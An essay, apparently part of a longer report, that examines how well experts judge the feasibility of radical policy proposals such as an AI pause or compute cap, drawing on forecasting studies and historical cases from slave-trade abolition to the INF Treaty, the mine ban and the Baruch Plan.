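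Jones and Baumgartner later tested the theory on US federal spending since the Second World War. They calculated the annual percentage change in each category of spending and plotted how often changes of each size occurred. If a government responded in proportion to many independent pressures, these changes should form a bell curve. The real distribution had a much taller peak near zero and many more huge changes. Changes five standard deviations from the average, which occur less than once in a million cases on a bell curve, are far more common in real budgets.

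This pattern makes "no change" an excellent forecast in most years and a terrible one in a few. Suppose that a programme's budget grows by 2 per cent in 18 years out of 20 and doubles in each of the other two. A forecaster who says every year that it will stay about the same is right 90 per cent of the time. By the end, though, the budget is

1.02¹⁸ × 2² ≈ 5.7

times its original size. The 18 years that she got right account for growth of only 43 per cent, and the two that she got wrong for a fourfold increase. With "stand your ground" laws, someone who predicted each January from 1995 that no other state would pass one that year would have been right ten times in a row before being wrong in 2005 and very wrong in 2006.

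An AI pause or a compute cap would be one of the large jumps that Baumgartner and Jones's theory describes. The theory gives sceptics good reason to expect no such jump in any particular year, but it also implies that several years without one are weak evidence about what governments would do after an accident. It doesn't predict when jumps will happen. Most campaigns for large changes never succeed, and nobody has a reliable way to tell beforehand which ones will. If experts on a subject could tell, their judgements would be much more informative than a base rate.

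### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasts, published as *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over two decades, he asked 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism to estimate the probabilities of future events. They made 27,450 judgements, according to *The Predictive Power of Political Pundits* (Metaxas and Leigh, 2013). Each judgement usually divided the probability among three possible outcomes, which makes about 82,000 separate forecasts.

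Tetlock compared the experts with an imaginary chimpanzee that gave every outcome the same chance. The experts discriminated better than the chimpanzee, as would anyone who discriminates at all, but their calibration was worse. On the combined score they were only slightly ahead. Their style of thinking mattered more than their politics. The experts Tetlock called foxes, who drew on many small ideas, did consistently better than those he called hedgehogs, who explained everything with one big idea. Journalists prefer confident guests, so the experts the public hears most often are likely to be hedgehogs.

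*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, confirms that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields. They also had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of base rates for changes of leader, economic indicators and changes of policy. The finding about policy changes is not encouraging for feasibility verdicts, and it is the closest thing in Tetlock's work to a direct test of them. The paper does reject the claim, often made by reviewers, that Tetlock's earlier work had shown experts to be worse than monkeys with darts.

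Most public judgements are never tested. Metaxas and Leigh went through about 32 hours of two Australian political talk shows, broadcast before the 2007 and 2010 elections, and found only 20 predictions that could have turned out wrong. The pundits got 13 of them right, though several were only about the date of the next election. Usually the pundits hedged so heavily that no outcome could have proved them wrong.

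### Borders and bombs over 25 years

Tetlock's main study covered events up to about five years ahead. An AI treaty might take much longer, and the later paper is one of the few tests of forecasts that far ahead. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 to estimate the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers chose countries where a change was conceivable but unlikely. Over 25 years, a change occurred in 5 of the 42 nuclear cases (12 per cent) and 9 of the 40 border cases (23 per cent).

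The specialists on nuclear weapons were more accurate than the other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Nearly all of the difference came from better discrimination. Over 10 and 25 years, these specialists also clearly beat both a forecast of no change and a forecast of the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. The specialists on borders did no better than non-specialists, scoring 0.097 against 0.092.

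Tetlock and colleagues also counted how often each group was right when it put the chance of change below 50 per cent (which we treat as a "no") or above it (a "yes"). The percentages below come from their counts and combine all three periods.

| Forecasters | Change came, all forecasts | Change came after a "no" | Changes given a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 8% | 2% | 74% |
| Others, on nuclear status | 6% | 4% | 41% |
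| Border specialists | 13% | 9% | 37% |
| Others, on borders | 14% | 10% | 34% |

Border specialists were right 90 per cent of the time, but someone who always predicted no change would have been right in 87 per cent of the same cases. The specialists failed to foresee almost two-thirds of the changes that occurred. When they predicted no change, change still occurred 9 per cent of the time, only slightly less than the 13 per cent across all border cases. Nuclear specialists' predictions of no change were much more informative, since change followed only 2 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent across all nuclear cases.

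The evidence is thin. Only four people in 1988 and eleven in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists, and the five nuclear changes were three distinct ones, by India, Pakistan and North Korea, with two counted twice because both surveys covered them. Participants spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and that the period was calm. They don't establish why expertise helped people forecast nuclear changes but not border changes. A plausible reason is that a nuclear weapon takes years of visible preparation by a government that has decided to build it, while borders often move because of a war or the collapse of a state.

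The forecasters also tended to underestimate how much risk accumulates over time. A 10 per cent chance in every five years compounds to about 41 per cent over 25 years, but most forecasters who began with a five-year estimate of 10 per cent or more raised it too little for the longer period. Someone who makes the same mistake about a proposal will tend to go from reasonably judging that it will not be adopted soon to wrongly concluding that it never will be.

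### Pessimists and social scientists

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, regularly asks experts for the probability of specific events. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little checked the forecasts for 69 possible events that would be bad for democracy, with about 254 forecasts per event. The events ranged from deadly violence over an election result to a presidential pardon for an ally. On average the experts gave them a 45 per cent chance, but 22 per cent happened. The gap was wider for the October 2024 forecasts, which averaged 44 per cent, while 11 per cent of the events happened.

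Individual forecasts had an average squared error of 0.20. Forecasting the base rate of 22 per cent for every event would have given an error of 0.17, so the typical expert did worse than that. Taking the median of the experts' forecasts for each event also reduced the error to 0.17. Correcting individual forecasts for the experts' usual pessimism reduced the error to 0.14, and doing both reduced it to 0.10. Little does not report testing the correction on events other than those he used to derive it, so its true benefit is probably smaller.

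Even without the correction, the median forecasts distinguished well between events that happened and events that did not. Of the 16 events with a median above 75 per cent, 13 happened. Of the 40 with a median below 50 per cent, only one did, the indictment of President Biden's son Hunter by the end of 2023. The experts were therefore very reliable when, as a group, they judged an event unlikely. Individual forecasts below 10 per cent were also close to the truth. They averaged 5 per cent, and the events happened 3 per cent of the time.

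We can't tell from this whether the experts overestimate the probability of bad events or of change in general, because Bright Line Watch asked about too few neutral or good events for Little to compare. If they overestimate change in general, a low estimate for an AI pause is, if anything, too high. If they are only pessimistic, those who want a pause may underestimate its chances. The experts with the lowest opinion of American democracy made the worst forecasts, which were barely better than answering 50 per cent each time. This is a reason to ask how forecasters feel about a proposal before relying on their forecasts.

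*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test, in which teams of social scientists forecast 12 measures of social trends, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, month by month for a year. The organisers gave each team three years of past data and compared the forecasts with those from three crude methods: the historical average, a straight trend line and a random walk, which in its simplest form predicts that next month will look like this one.

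In the first round, 86 teams did worse on average than the crude methods on 9 of the 12 subjects, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change*. In the second round, six months later, 120 teams did worse on 8 of the 12. The scientists were no more accurate than a sample of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if a member had published on the subject, if they worked from data and if they kept their models simple, but teams that were more confident in their expertise did no better. About 80 per cent of the participants had never made forecasts before, so the study is partly a test of beginners. The tournaments took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when experts might have been expected to foresee changes that extrapolating from past trends would miss.

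### Court cases and superforecasters

Simple methods have beaten specialists in law as well. Before the US Supreme Court heard the cases of its 2002 term, Theodore Ruger, Pauline Kim, Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn asked 83 legal experts to predict the outcomes of cases in their own fields. They also built a statistical model that used six facts about each case, such as the lower court it came from, the area of law and the type of party bringing the appeal, but not the legal arguments. The model correctly predicted whether the court would uphold the lower court's ruling in 75 per cent of the cases, compared with 59 per cent for the experts. On the votes of individual justices, the two were about equal, at 67 and 68 per cent. The experts did worse on outcomes largely because they misjudged the justices in the middle, whose votes decided close cases.

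The model could learn from more than 600 earlier decisions by the same nine justices. There is no such record for a legislature considering an AI pause, so a modeller would first have to decide which other laws to count as similar.

Another way to improve on experts is to find people with a talent for forecasting. In the early 2010s IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in forecasting world events. Tetlock's team recruited thousands of volunteers and called roughly the best 2 per cent superforecasters. They stayed accurate from year to year on subjects in which they had no training, and luck alone would not explain that consistency.

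How far the best amateur forecasters surpass experts is less clear. A newspaper famously reported that they had beaten American intelligence analysts by 30 per cent. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin traced the claim to an unpublished study that used a better method to combine the amateurs' forecasts than the analysts'. With similar methods, the advantage shrank to about 10 per cent and was not statistically significant. Leech and Yagudin are in the forecasting business, so they had no motive to understate the advantage. They add that hardly any research compares the best forecasters with the best experts. In one project on 217 questions about infectious disease, experienced forecasters beat the average expert by only 3 per cent, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best.

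Good forecasters can be slow to foresee sudden changes. In early December 2021, American intelligence agencies were already warning of a notable risk that Russia would invade Ukraine, but users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did not put the chance above 50 per cent until mid-February 2022. On 18 February, six days before the invasion, forecasters gave only a 15 per cent chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv. The agencies had information that the public lacked. Insiders may have a similar advantage on AI policy, since a minister's staff can know that a bill is coming well before anyone outside. However, Metaculus gave one of the earliest warnings about COVID-19, when many health experts were playing it down.

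### What carries over to radical proposals

We can use the 25-year forecasts to estimate how much an expert's "no" should lower our estimate of a proposal's chance of adoption. Suppose we start at 5 per cent. Border specialists said "no" to 63 per cent of the changes that happened and 98 per cent of those that did not, so their "no" multiplies the odds of adoption by 0.63 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.64. That lowers the chance to a little over 3 per cent. For nuclear specialists the multiplier is about 0.27, which lowers it to 1.4 per cent. Both groups' opinions are useful, but a "no" from either still leaves an unlikely proposal possible. The choice of reference class matters more, since we would start near 1 per cent if we used bills in Congress and near 50 per cent if we used state policies.

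This calculation treats forecasts of 40 per cent and zero as the same "no", although someone who calls a pause impossible surely means something stronger. Tetlock's study can't measure how much stronger, because participants could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and he told them to choose zero if the probability seemed closer to zero than to 10 per cent. Zeros, which made up 65 per cent of all answers, could therefore mean anything from a 4 per cent chance to complete impossibility, and people argue over this range when they discuss radical proposals.

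Averaging the opinions of several experts would reduce their individual errors, because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low, but it would not remove an error they all share. In Little's data, correcting for the experts' shared pessimism improved individual forecasts twice as much as taking the median did. He could make that correction only because he had 69 known outcomes from which to measure the bias, and nobody has that many for bans on advanced technologies. If specialists in AI policy share a mistaken belief that governments never restrain a profitable industry, surveying 200 of them would not correct it.

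Most of these tests also concern ordinary events over short periods, such as elections, indictments and next year's opinion polls. Few concern whether a government will adopt a policy, and none assesses judgements of conditional feasibility.

When a rare event doesn't happen for a long time, forecasters who underestimated its risk can score better than those who judged it more accurately. In 1997 Tetlock asked his forecasters for the chance of a nuclear war in the next ten years. Specialists on nuclear weapons gave an average of 5 per cent, and the others gave 13 per cent. No war came, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out in that period. The specialists' average Brier score worsened to 0.85, and the others' to only 0.73.

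## Proposals dismissed as unrealistic and later adopted

Governments have adopted some proposals that critics had dismissed as unrealistic. As Southwood and Wiens argue, adoption alone does not prove the critics wrong, so we also need to know how each change came about and whether the critics had good reasons. We cannot use these cases to estimate how often such judgements are wrong, because they leave out the proposals that were never adopted.

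### The British slave trade

On 18 April 1791 William Wilberforce asked the House of Commons for permission to introduce a bill to stop the import of more slaves into the British West Indies. Thomas Clarkson, who collected evidence for the campaign, summarised the two-day debate in a history published in 1808. One member, Grosvenor, said he had twenty reasons for opposing the motion but needed to give only the first, "that the thing was impossible". Lord John Russell called abolition "visionary and delusive", and Lord Sheffield called it "impracticable". The Commons rejected the motion by 163 votes to 88. Clarkson was a partisan who wrote after his side had won, but he set out his opponents' arguments at length.

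Grosvenor made the opponents' main argument, that Britain could only hand the slave trade to foreigners, who would carry it on without British rules for the treatment of captives. Sir William Yonge agreed that Britain "might abandon her share of this trade, but she could not abolish it". He pointed out that a committee of the French National Assembly had rejected abolition, and that France and Spain were paying bounties to their own slave traders. William Smith, an ally of Wilberforce, replied that the motion only forbade imports into Britain's own colonies, and asked what was impossible about that. Grosvenor had judged a more ambitious proposal than the one before the House, the mistake Southwood calls substantive slippage.

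Many members also believed that the colonies could not keep up their workforce without new captives. William Pitt, the prime minister, thought this the chief objection and used statistics from Jamaica to answer it. In the twenty years to 1788, deaths among slaves there had exceeded births by about 1 per cent of the slave population a year. But these deaths included newly imported Africans, many of whom died soon after they landed. Ending the trade would end these deaths, so Pitt expected the population to hold steady or grow.

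The abolitionists were poor forecasters too. On the first evening Pitt said there was every reason to expect that a full discussion would lead to abolition, and the next night his side lost by 75 votes. Edmund Burke, who was more cautious, had once drafted a bill that would only regulate the trade, because he saw little hope of immediate abolition. He burned the draft when Wilberforce took up the cause. Pitt also called it "insanity" to talk of freeing the slaves before their condition had improved. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) recounts that Parliament voted to free them 42 years later, at a cost of £20 million.

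The trade itself lasted another 16 years. In 1792 the Commons voted for gradual abolition, but the House of Lords reversed the decision, according to EBSCO's *Act on the Abolition of the Slave Trade in the British Empire*. The Commons had chosen 1 January 1796 as the date for the trade to end. Charles James Fox complained in an 1806 speech, reprinted in African Business' *Slavery* (2011), that the House had not taken a single step towards ending the trade.

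Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, lists causes historians have suggested for the delay in abolition, including divided cabinets, a hostile royal family, the strength of the West India planters in Parliament, and a suspicion that abolitionists sympathised with the French revolutionaries. UK Parliament's *Drive for abolition slowed by external events* attributes the delay mainly to the French Revolution and the slave uprising in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. Britain lost more than 40,000 lives trying to seize the colony.

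A few years later the same uprising helped the abolitionists. According to EBSCO, the Caribbean rebellions convinced many in Parliament that ending the slave trade was in Britain's interest. Lord Howick, who led for the government in February 1807, argued that Saint-Domingue had imported unusually large numbers of Africans before the revolt, and that people still angry about recent wrongs were the most likely to rebel (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*). So an observer in 1792 could have foreseen that the revolt would affect British policy but been wrong about the direction.

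Progress was uneven even at the end. In 1804 the Commons passed an abolition bill by 69 votes to 36, but it failed in the Lords, and in 1805 the Commons rejected another, according to Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning*. Pitt died in January 1806, and Lord Grenville formed a more sympathetic government. Its law officers introduced a bill to stop British traders from supplying slaves to foreign territories. Wilberforce and his allies seemed to pay the bill little attention, and their opponents did not grasp its reach until the third reading, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*. Discovering Bristol estimates that the act destroyed between two-thirds and three-quarters of the British trade. The following February, Howick described what was left as a remnant. The Commons then approved full abolition by 283 votes to 16, according to Twenty Trees'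 *Abolition of the Slave Trade*, which brought support among those voting from 35 to 95 per cent.

The act of 1807 ended the legal British trade, but Yonge's warning about rivals proved largely correct, as the Atlantic trade as a whole did not decline significantly in the following years. Britain had to send the navy after other countries' slave ships, with a few patrols at first and many more later. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this a sixty-year campaign and treat it as a rare exception, because states almost never accept heavy losses for a moral aim abroad. *Unanticipated consequences of "humanitarian intervention"* (2010) judges the campaign largely successful in the end, after far-reaching corrections. Pitt's forecast about the workforce was less accurate than Yonge's warning, as the number of enslaved people in the British West Indies kept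 falling until emancipation.

### Reagan's zero option

In the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed hundreds of intermediate-range nuclear missiles aimed at Western Europe, and in 1979 NATO planned to deploy 572 of its own in response. On 18 November 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union gave up all of its missiles of this kind. Secretary of State Alexander Haig had objected within the administration that this "zero option" was "not negotiable" and would look like a propaganda exercise, according to the History News Network. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan’s Zero Option* reports that arms control specialists called it "unrealistic". In ADST's *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016), a collection of diplomats' memories, one American recalls that people generally believed the Soviets would never accept anything close to it. Hindsight may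 have shaped such later recollections, but Haig published his verdict in 1984, three years before the two countries agreed to eliminate these missiles.

Critics of the zero option had a strong case, because it would have required the Soviet Union to remove 1,100 missiles in return for a promise not to deploy American missiles that did not yet exist. Wittner reports in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that some officials later described the offer as a ploy to make the negotiations fail, so that the United States could deploy its missiles while reassuring the public. Other officials denied this. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who had pressed for the zero option, did not mind that it might be impossible to negotiate. The Soviet Union promptly rejected it.

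The Soviet leaders Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko all refused to compromise, and the United States began deploying its missiles in late 1983. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. At a summit in Reykjavik in the autumn of 1986, he said he would reconsider a treaty limited to these missiles. Until then the Soviets had insisted on tying any such treaty to limits on American missile defence. According to *Milestones*, a history by the US State Department, he also proposed including shorter-range missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty he and Reagan signed in December 1987 therefore went further than the offer Haig had called "not negotiable".

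People still disagree about why the Soviet Union accepted the zero option. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the American missile deployment, after which "the Soviets folded". The reference article *Zero Option* gives most of the credit to Gorbachev, who made a series of one-sided concessions. The timing suggests that Gorbachev was the deciding factor, since the deployment had produced no agreement in more than a year under Andropov and Chernenko. But without the new missiles, the United States would have had less to trade, so the deployment may also have been necessary.

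Another judgement besides Haig's proved wrong. The United States came to demand inspections on Soviet soil, which it had never requested in earlier strategic negotiations. The diplomat in ADST's collection recalls that people thought these unattainable too, but the treaty included them. As agreement came closer, Western European governments unexpectedly resisted because they worried that they would face larger Soviet conventional forces without the missiles.

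A proposal that its drafters expect the other side to refuse is not usually adopted later. In early 1986 Gorbachev announced a plan to eliminate all nuclear weapons, which has not happened. According to his spokesman Andrey Grachev, whom the National Security Archive cites, the plan's drafters saw it much as the American drafters had seen the zero option.

For about three decades, the INF Treaty did what its supporters had promised. Within a few years, both sides had destroyed the missiles it banned. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a prohibited missile, and the treaty ended.

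### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 often appears beside these cases, but its best-known opponent, the American company DuPont, did not call it impossible. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, could destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, and Smith (1998) describes it as the leader of industry's opposition to further controls from 1975 to 1986. DuPont explained in a position statement that it had thought there was time for more research because the theory predicted only gradual losses of ozone over a long period. The campaign paper *Du Pont* quotes a statement from March 1988 in which the company still maintained that the evidence did not point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions".

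These claims are about whether cuts were needed, not whether governments could agree on them or companies could make them. The closest thing to a feasibility objection concerned substitutes. All 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers made in the United States in 1987 used CFCs. A spokeswoman for the appliance makers said the cuts would not be such a problem if something else became available in commercial quantities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Governments had already signed the protocol by then, so her concern was how to comply with it.

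Industry did reject the size of the cuts shortly before governments adopted them. In August 1986 the main American producers and users of CFCs cautiously accepted something like a freeze on emissions. Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) recounts that when the American delegation then argued for eliminating CFCs, the companies protested loudly that they had never agreed even to a 50 per cent cut. A year later the Montreal Protocol required cuts of 50 per cent. Smith instead describes DuPont lobbying for a quick and binding agreement from 1986. DuPont may have wanted a treaty, but a weaker one, and its statement of March 1988 is consistent with this.

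Accounts also differ on why DuPont changed its position. Dialogue Earth stresses technology. DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) points to the discovery of the ozone hole, the threat of domestic regulation, and the chance to sell newer, more profitable chemicals when CFCs were earning less. Grist attributes industry's 1986 shift to scientific evidence and denies that alternatives played any part.

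Technology alone is unlikely to have caused the shift, since the patent was already six years old. The ozone hole, which British scientists reported in 1985, was more recent and undermined DuPont's assumption that any ozone loss would be gradual. But the prospect of selling a substitute must have made it easier for DuPont to give up the old product.

In late March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency took this as a sign that substitutes could soon be readily available, and a Senate aide called it the "last nail in the coffin", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. The Montreal Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989 with a ten-year timetable, as the congressional auditor GAO described in a review of the search for substitutes. Governments later tightened the protocol. *The global search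 and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) credits it with halting 99 per cent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

### Anti-personnel mines

Six non-governmental organisations started a campaign to ban anti-personnel mines in 1992. Governments then dealt with mines under the Convention on Conventional Weapons. Its members were willing to discuss restrictions but could not agree even to put a ban on the agenda. In October 1996, at the end of a conference in Ottawa, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a ban. According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *International Strategy Conference*, he wanted them to adopt the text by October 1997. ICRC's *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* describes the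 fast-track negotiation that followed his invitation.

Campaigners gave Axworthy a standing ovation, but many diplomats doubted that it was wise to move so quickly or for Canada to act alone. Even many supporters of a ban "were sceptical", according to a 1998 account by Lawson and colleagues quoted in *The Ottawa Process*. These doubts were much milder than a claim that the ban was impossible, but they can be checked against the outcome because Axworthy had set a deadline. Governments met it. They finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, and 122 countries signed it that December, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*.

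Axworthy succeeded by going around the governments that objected. They could block a ban inside the older convention, but they could not stop other countries from writing a separate treaty. The campaigners also refused to weaken the ban to attract the United States. Their coordinator, Jody Williams, wanted "a true ban treaty, without exceptions, reservations or loopholes". The Arms Control Association's *Closing In on a Landmine Ban*, written before the Oslo talks, reported that many governments and campaign groups would rather the Americans stayed away than came to make substantial changes to the draft. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the treaty.

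Critics of the finished treaty doubted that it would matter. Kanwal (1997) asked in the headline of *Land mines ban*, a Times of India article, whether it was just a "feel good" convention. The treaty's record so far is mixed. More than 160 countries joined and together destroyed tens of millions of stored mines. But several of the largest armies kept the weapon, and Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia.

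### Same-sex marriage

Evan Wolfson argued for same-sex marriage in a paper at Harvard Law School in 1983, then spent years trying to persuade other gay activists to fight for it. Matt Foreman, who later led the National Gay and Lesbian Task Force, told Time that many of them had said to Wolfson that the country was not ready "and, by the way, you're crazy". Time wrote in 2004 that only a decade earlier everyone, straight and gay, "knew gay marriage itself was impossible". The article appeared just before same-sex couples began to marry in Massachusetts, so it may exaggerate the contrast with earlier opinion. But national legalisation was still 11 years away, and nobody could have known it would come.

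Older evidence on same-sex marriage supports the general picture. Issenberg, in *The ACLU's Long Fight For Marriage Equality*, writes that no major organisation seriously explored the idea until the American Civil Liberties Union assigned it to an intern in 1985. Before that, only lone plaintiffs had sued, with no legal strategy or funding. According to HuffPost, three couples in Hawaii sued in the early 1990s against the wishes of established gay-rights leaders. They won an encouraging ruling from the state's highest court. Much of what Wolfson wrote about that ruling in *Crossing the Threshold* responds to critics within the gay community.

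Some of these critics objected to marriage itself as an "inherently problematic" institution that gay people should not want to enter. Cathy Renna, a former spokeswoman for a gay-rights group, told WNYC's *The Long, Winding Path of Same-Sex Marriage* that many of the movement's leaders saw themselves as sexual revolutionaries, and that others had more urgent work to do. An activist who said "not marriage" could therefore have meant that it was unwinnable, undesirable or not the priority, and only the first is a judgement about feasibility.

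People who thought the United States was not ready for same-sex marriage were right for a long time. In 1996, when Gallup found that 27 per cent of Americans supported legal recognition, Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied same-sex marriages federal recognition. Between 1993 and 2003, legislators in 48 states introduced bills to restrict marriage to opposite-sex couples. Massachusetts became the first state to allow same-sex marriage in 2004, and New York was only the sixth in 2011. But the Supreme Court struck down the central part of the federal law in 2013, and in 2015 it ordered every state to allow same-sex marriage. By then Gallup put support at 60 per cent.

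At least one commentator in 1996 saw reason to doubt that the obstacle would last. *Of Gay Marriage and the Heartbreak Kid*, published in the Los Angeles Times that May, noted that about as many Americans opposed discrimination against gay people as opposed same-sex marriage. It concluded that the opposition was "not as deeply rooted as the right anticipates", but that only a political battle would settle the matter. The argument rested on published polls, so critics could have checked it. It did not predict when same-sex marriage would become legal, and ten years later Massachusetts was the only US state to have legalised it.

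Once the policy was adopted, its supporters almost immediately got what they had asked for, because couples could marry in any state as soon as officials obeyed the court. No rival could undo the policy's effect by refusing to take part.

### Stay-at-home orders

In early 2020 governments told billions of people to stay at home to slow the spread of COVID-19, which few would have predicted a year earlier. However, documents from before the pandemic do not show that experts had dismissed the measure as unrealistic. WHO's *Non-pharmaceutical public health measures*, its 2019 guidance on influenza, covers contact tracing, isolating sick people, quarantining those exposed to them, closing schools, changing workplaces and avoiding crowds. It has no heading for a general stay-at-home order, but this omission does not show that WHO considered one unrealistic.

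Earlier planners had discussed much narrower measures. CDC's *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (2017) said that American authorities might recommend voluntary home quarantine for people who lived with a patient. A blogger on *The WHO NPI Guidance* (2019) called quarantine "basically useless" against influenza because people without symptoms can spread it. That objection was about effectiveness, and it concerned influenza rather than COVID-19. WHO's guidance on COVID-19 (2020) supported quarantine for people exposed to the virus, but only as part of a wider package of measures. For influenza, WHO (2026) suggests voluntary quarantine of exposed people in severe epidemics, but rates the certainty of the evidence as very low and warns that quarantine may not be feasible everywhere.

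Stay-at-home orders do not belong in the comparison because, without a documented dismissal, there is no judgement to check. They do show that a government in an emergency can adopt a measure that hardly anyone had bothered to reject.

### What gave way, and how long it took

The other five proposals took between 14 months and 19 years to go from dismissal to adoption.

| Proposal | Dismissal | Adoption | Lag | What changed | Result |
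|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the British slave trade | 1791 | 1807 | 16 years | Fear of revolution faded, a new government took office, and an earlier act shrank the trade | Ended the legal British trade; other countries' trade continued for decades |
| Remove intermediate-range missiles | 1981 | 1987 | 6 years | A new Soviet leader | Worked for about 30 years; ended in 2019 |
| Limit CFC production | 1975 (as unnecessary) | 1987 | 12 years | Ozone hole, threat of regulation, profitable substitutes | Nearly all production stopped |
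| Ban anti-personnel mines | 1996 | 1997 | 14 months | Supporters negotiated without the opponents | Major powers stayed out; five European members chose to leave |
| Allow same-sex marriage across the United States | 1996 | 2015 | 19 years | Public opinion and court rulings | Worked at once |

The lags depend on where the count starts. Same-sex marriage took 32 years from Wolfson's student paper, and the mine ban took five years from the start of the campaign. Counting the ozone case from industry's rejection of a 50 per cent cut shortens its lag from 12 years to about one.

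Going by the dates in the table, a critic who said "not within five years" about each proposal would have been right about all of them except the mine ban. A critic who said "not within twenty years" would have been wrong every time, but only because the table was limited to proposals that were later adopted. Most of the critics gave no date. Haig's "not negotiable" was accurate while Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko were in power, and would have been a good forecast if he had limited it to their time in office.

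Most of the stated obstacles were real. The Soviet leadership refused the zero option, most Americans opposed same-sex marriage, and the largest military powers rejected the mine ban. The clearest exception is the claim that imports of enslaved people into Britain's own colonies could not be stopped, since Parliament could forbid them whenever a majority agreed. Pitt underestimated the labour shortage, but it did not prevent Parliament from acting.

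Objections about countries that would not adopt a policy held up better than objections about the people who had to vote on it. Yonge said that other nations would continue the slave trade, and they did. The refusal of some states to join still weakens the mine ban. In both cases the objection failed to predict whether governments would adopt the policy but was a fair guide to how well it would work. Favaro and Clark raise the same objection to a pause by a single AI laboratory. Even with some states missing, the mine ban reduces the number of mines, because members destroy theirs. Partial membership would achieve less for a compute cap that omitted the United States or China, because nearly all frontier developers work in those two countries.

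Some critics were better placed than others to foresee the change. The sceptics of the mine ban were best placed, because fifty governments had already pledged at Ottawa to work together for a ban and Axworthy's plan did not need the consent of the rest. Opponents of abolition had a warning as early as 1792, when the Commons voted to end the slave trade gradually, but the reversals of the next 13 years would have made that warning easy to dismiss. DuPont knew about its own substitute for CFCs long before most legislators did, so its public position did not reliably show what it could do. On same-sex marriage, the polls on discrimination gave a clue to the direction of change but not its speed.

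The change that made the zero option possible was the hardest to predict. In November 1981 Brezhnev was 74 and in poor health, so it was easy to foresee that the Soviet Union would soon have a new leader. But a forecaster who expected the new leader to accept Reagan's offer would have been wrong about Andropov in 1982 and Chernenko in 1984. By then, about a year before Gorbachev took over, it would have seemed reasonable to conclude that Soviet policy did not depend on who was in charge.

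## Proposals never adopted, and technologies held back

Stalin refused a plan for controlling nuclear weapons that was far more ambitious than the zero option Gorbachev accepted four decades later, and no later Soviet leader took it up. The people who had called the plan hopeless were right. Such cases are less interesting than the abolition of the slave trade, but we need to include them to judge how far to trust a dismissal.

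### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official at the US State Department, proposed that a new United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants had worked out the details. Countries could keep civilian reactors under licence and inspection, and the United States would hand over its bombs in the last of several stages.

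President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN, and Baruch made it less acceptable to the Soviet Union. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that he ruled out any Security Council veto on atomic matters and wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He also made a survey of Soviet resources the first step, before the Americans had to give up much. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later by proposing a treaty that would keep the veto and give the United States three months to destroy its bombs.

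In December 1946 ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The negotiators admitted a stalemate in May 1948, according to Wu (1972) in *The Baruch Plan*, and they suspended the talks in November 1949, shortly after the first Soviet bomb test.

Many American officials had thought from the start that cooperation was futile. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the plan had little chance, and call its failure "overdetermined". Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb the Soviet programme. Carrying out the plan in stages, in whatever order, would have left one side exposed while it waited for the other to act. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have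 given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different circumstances, such as Stalin dying in 1945, might have produced an agreement.

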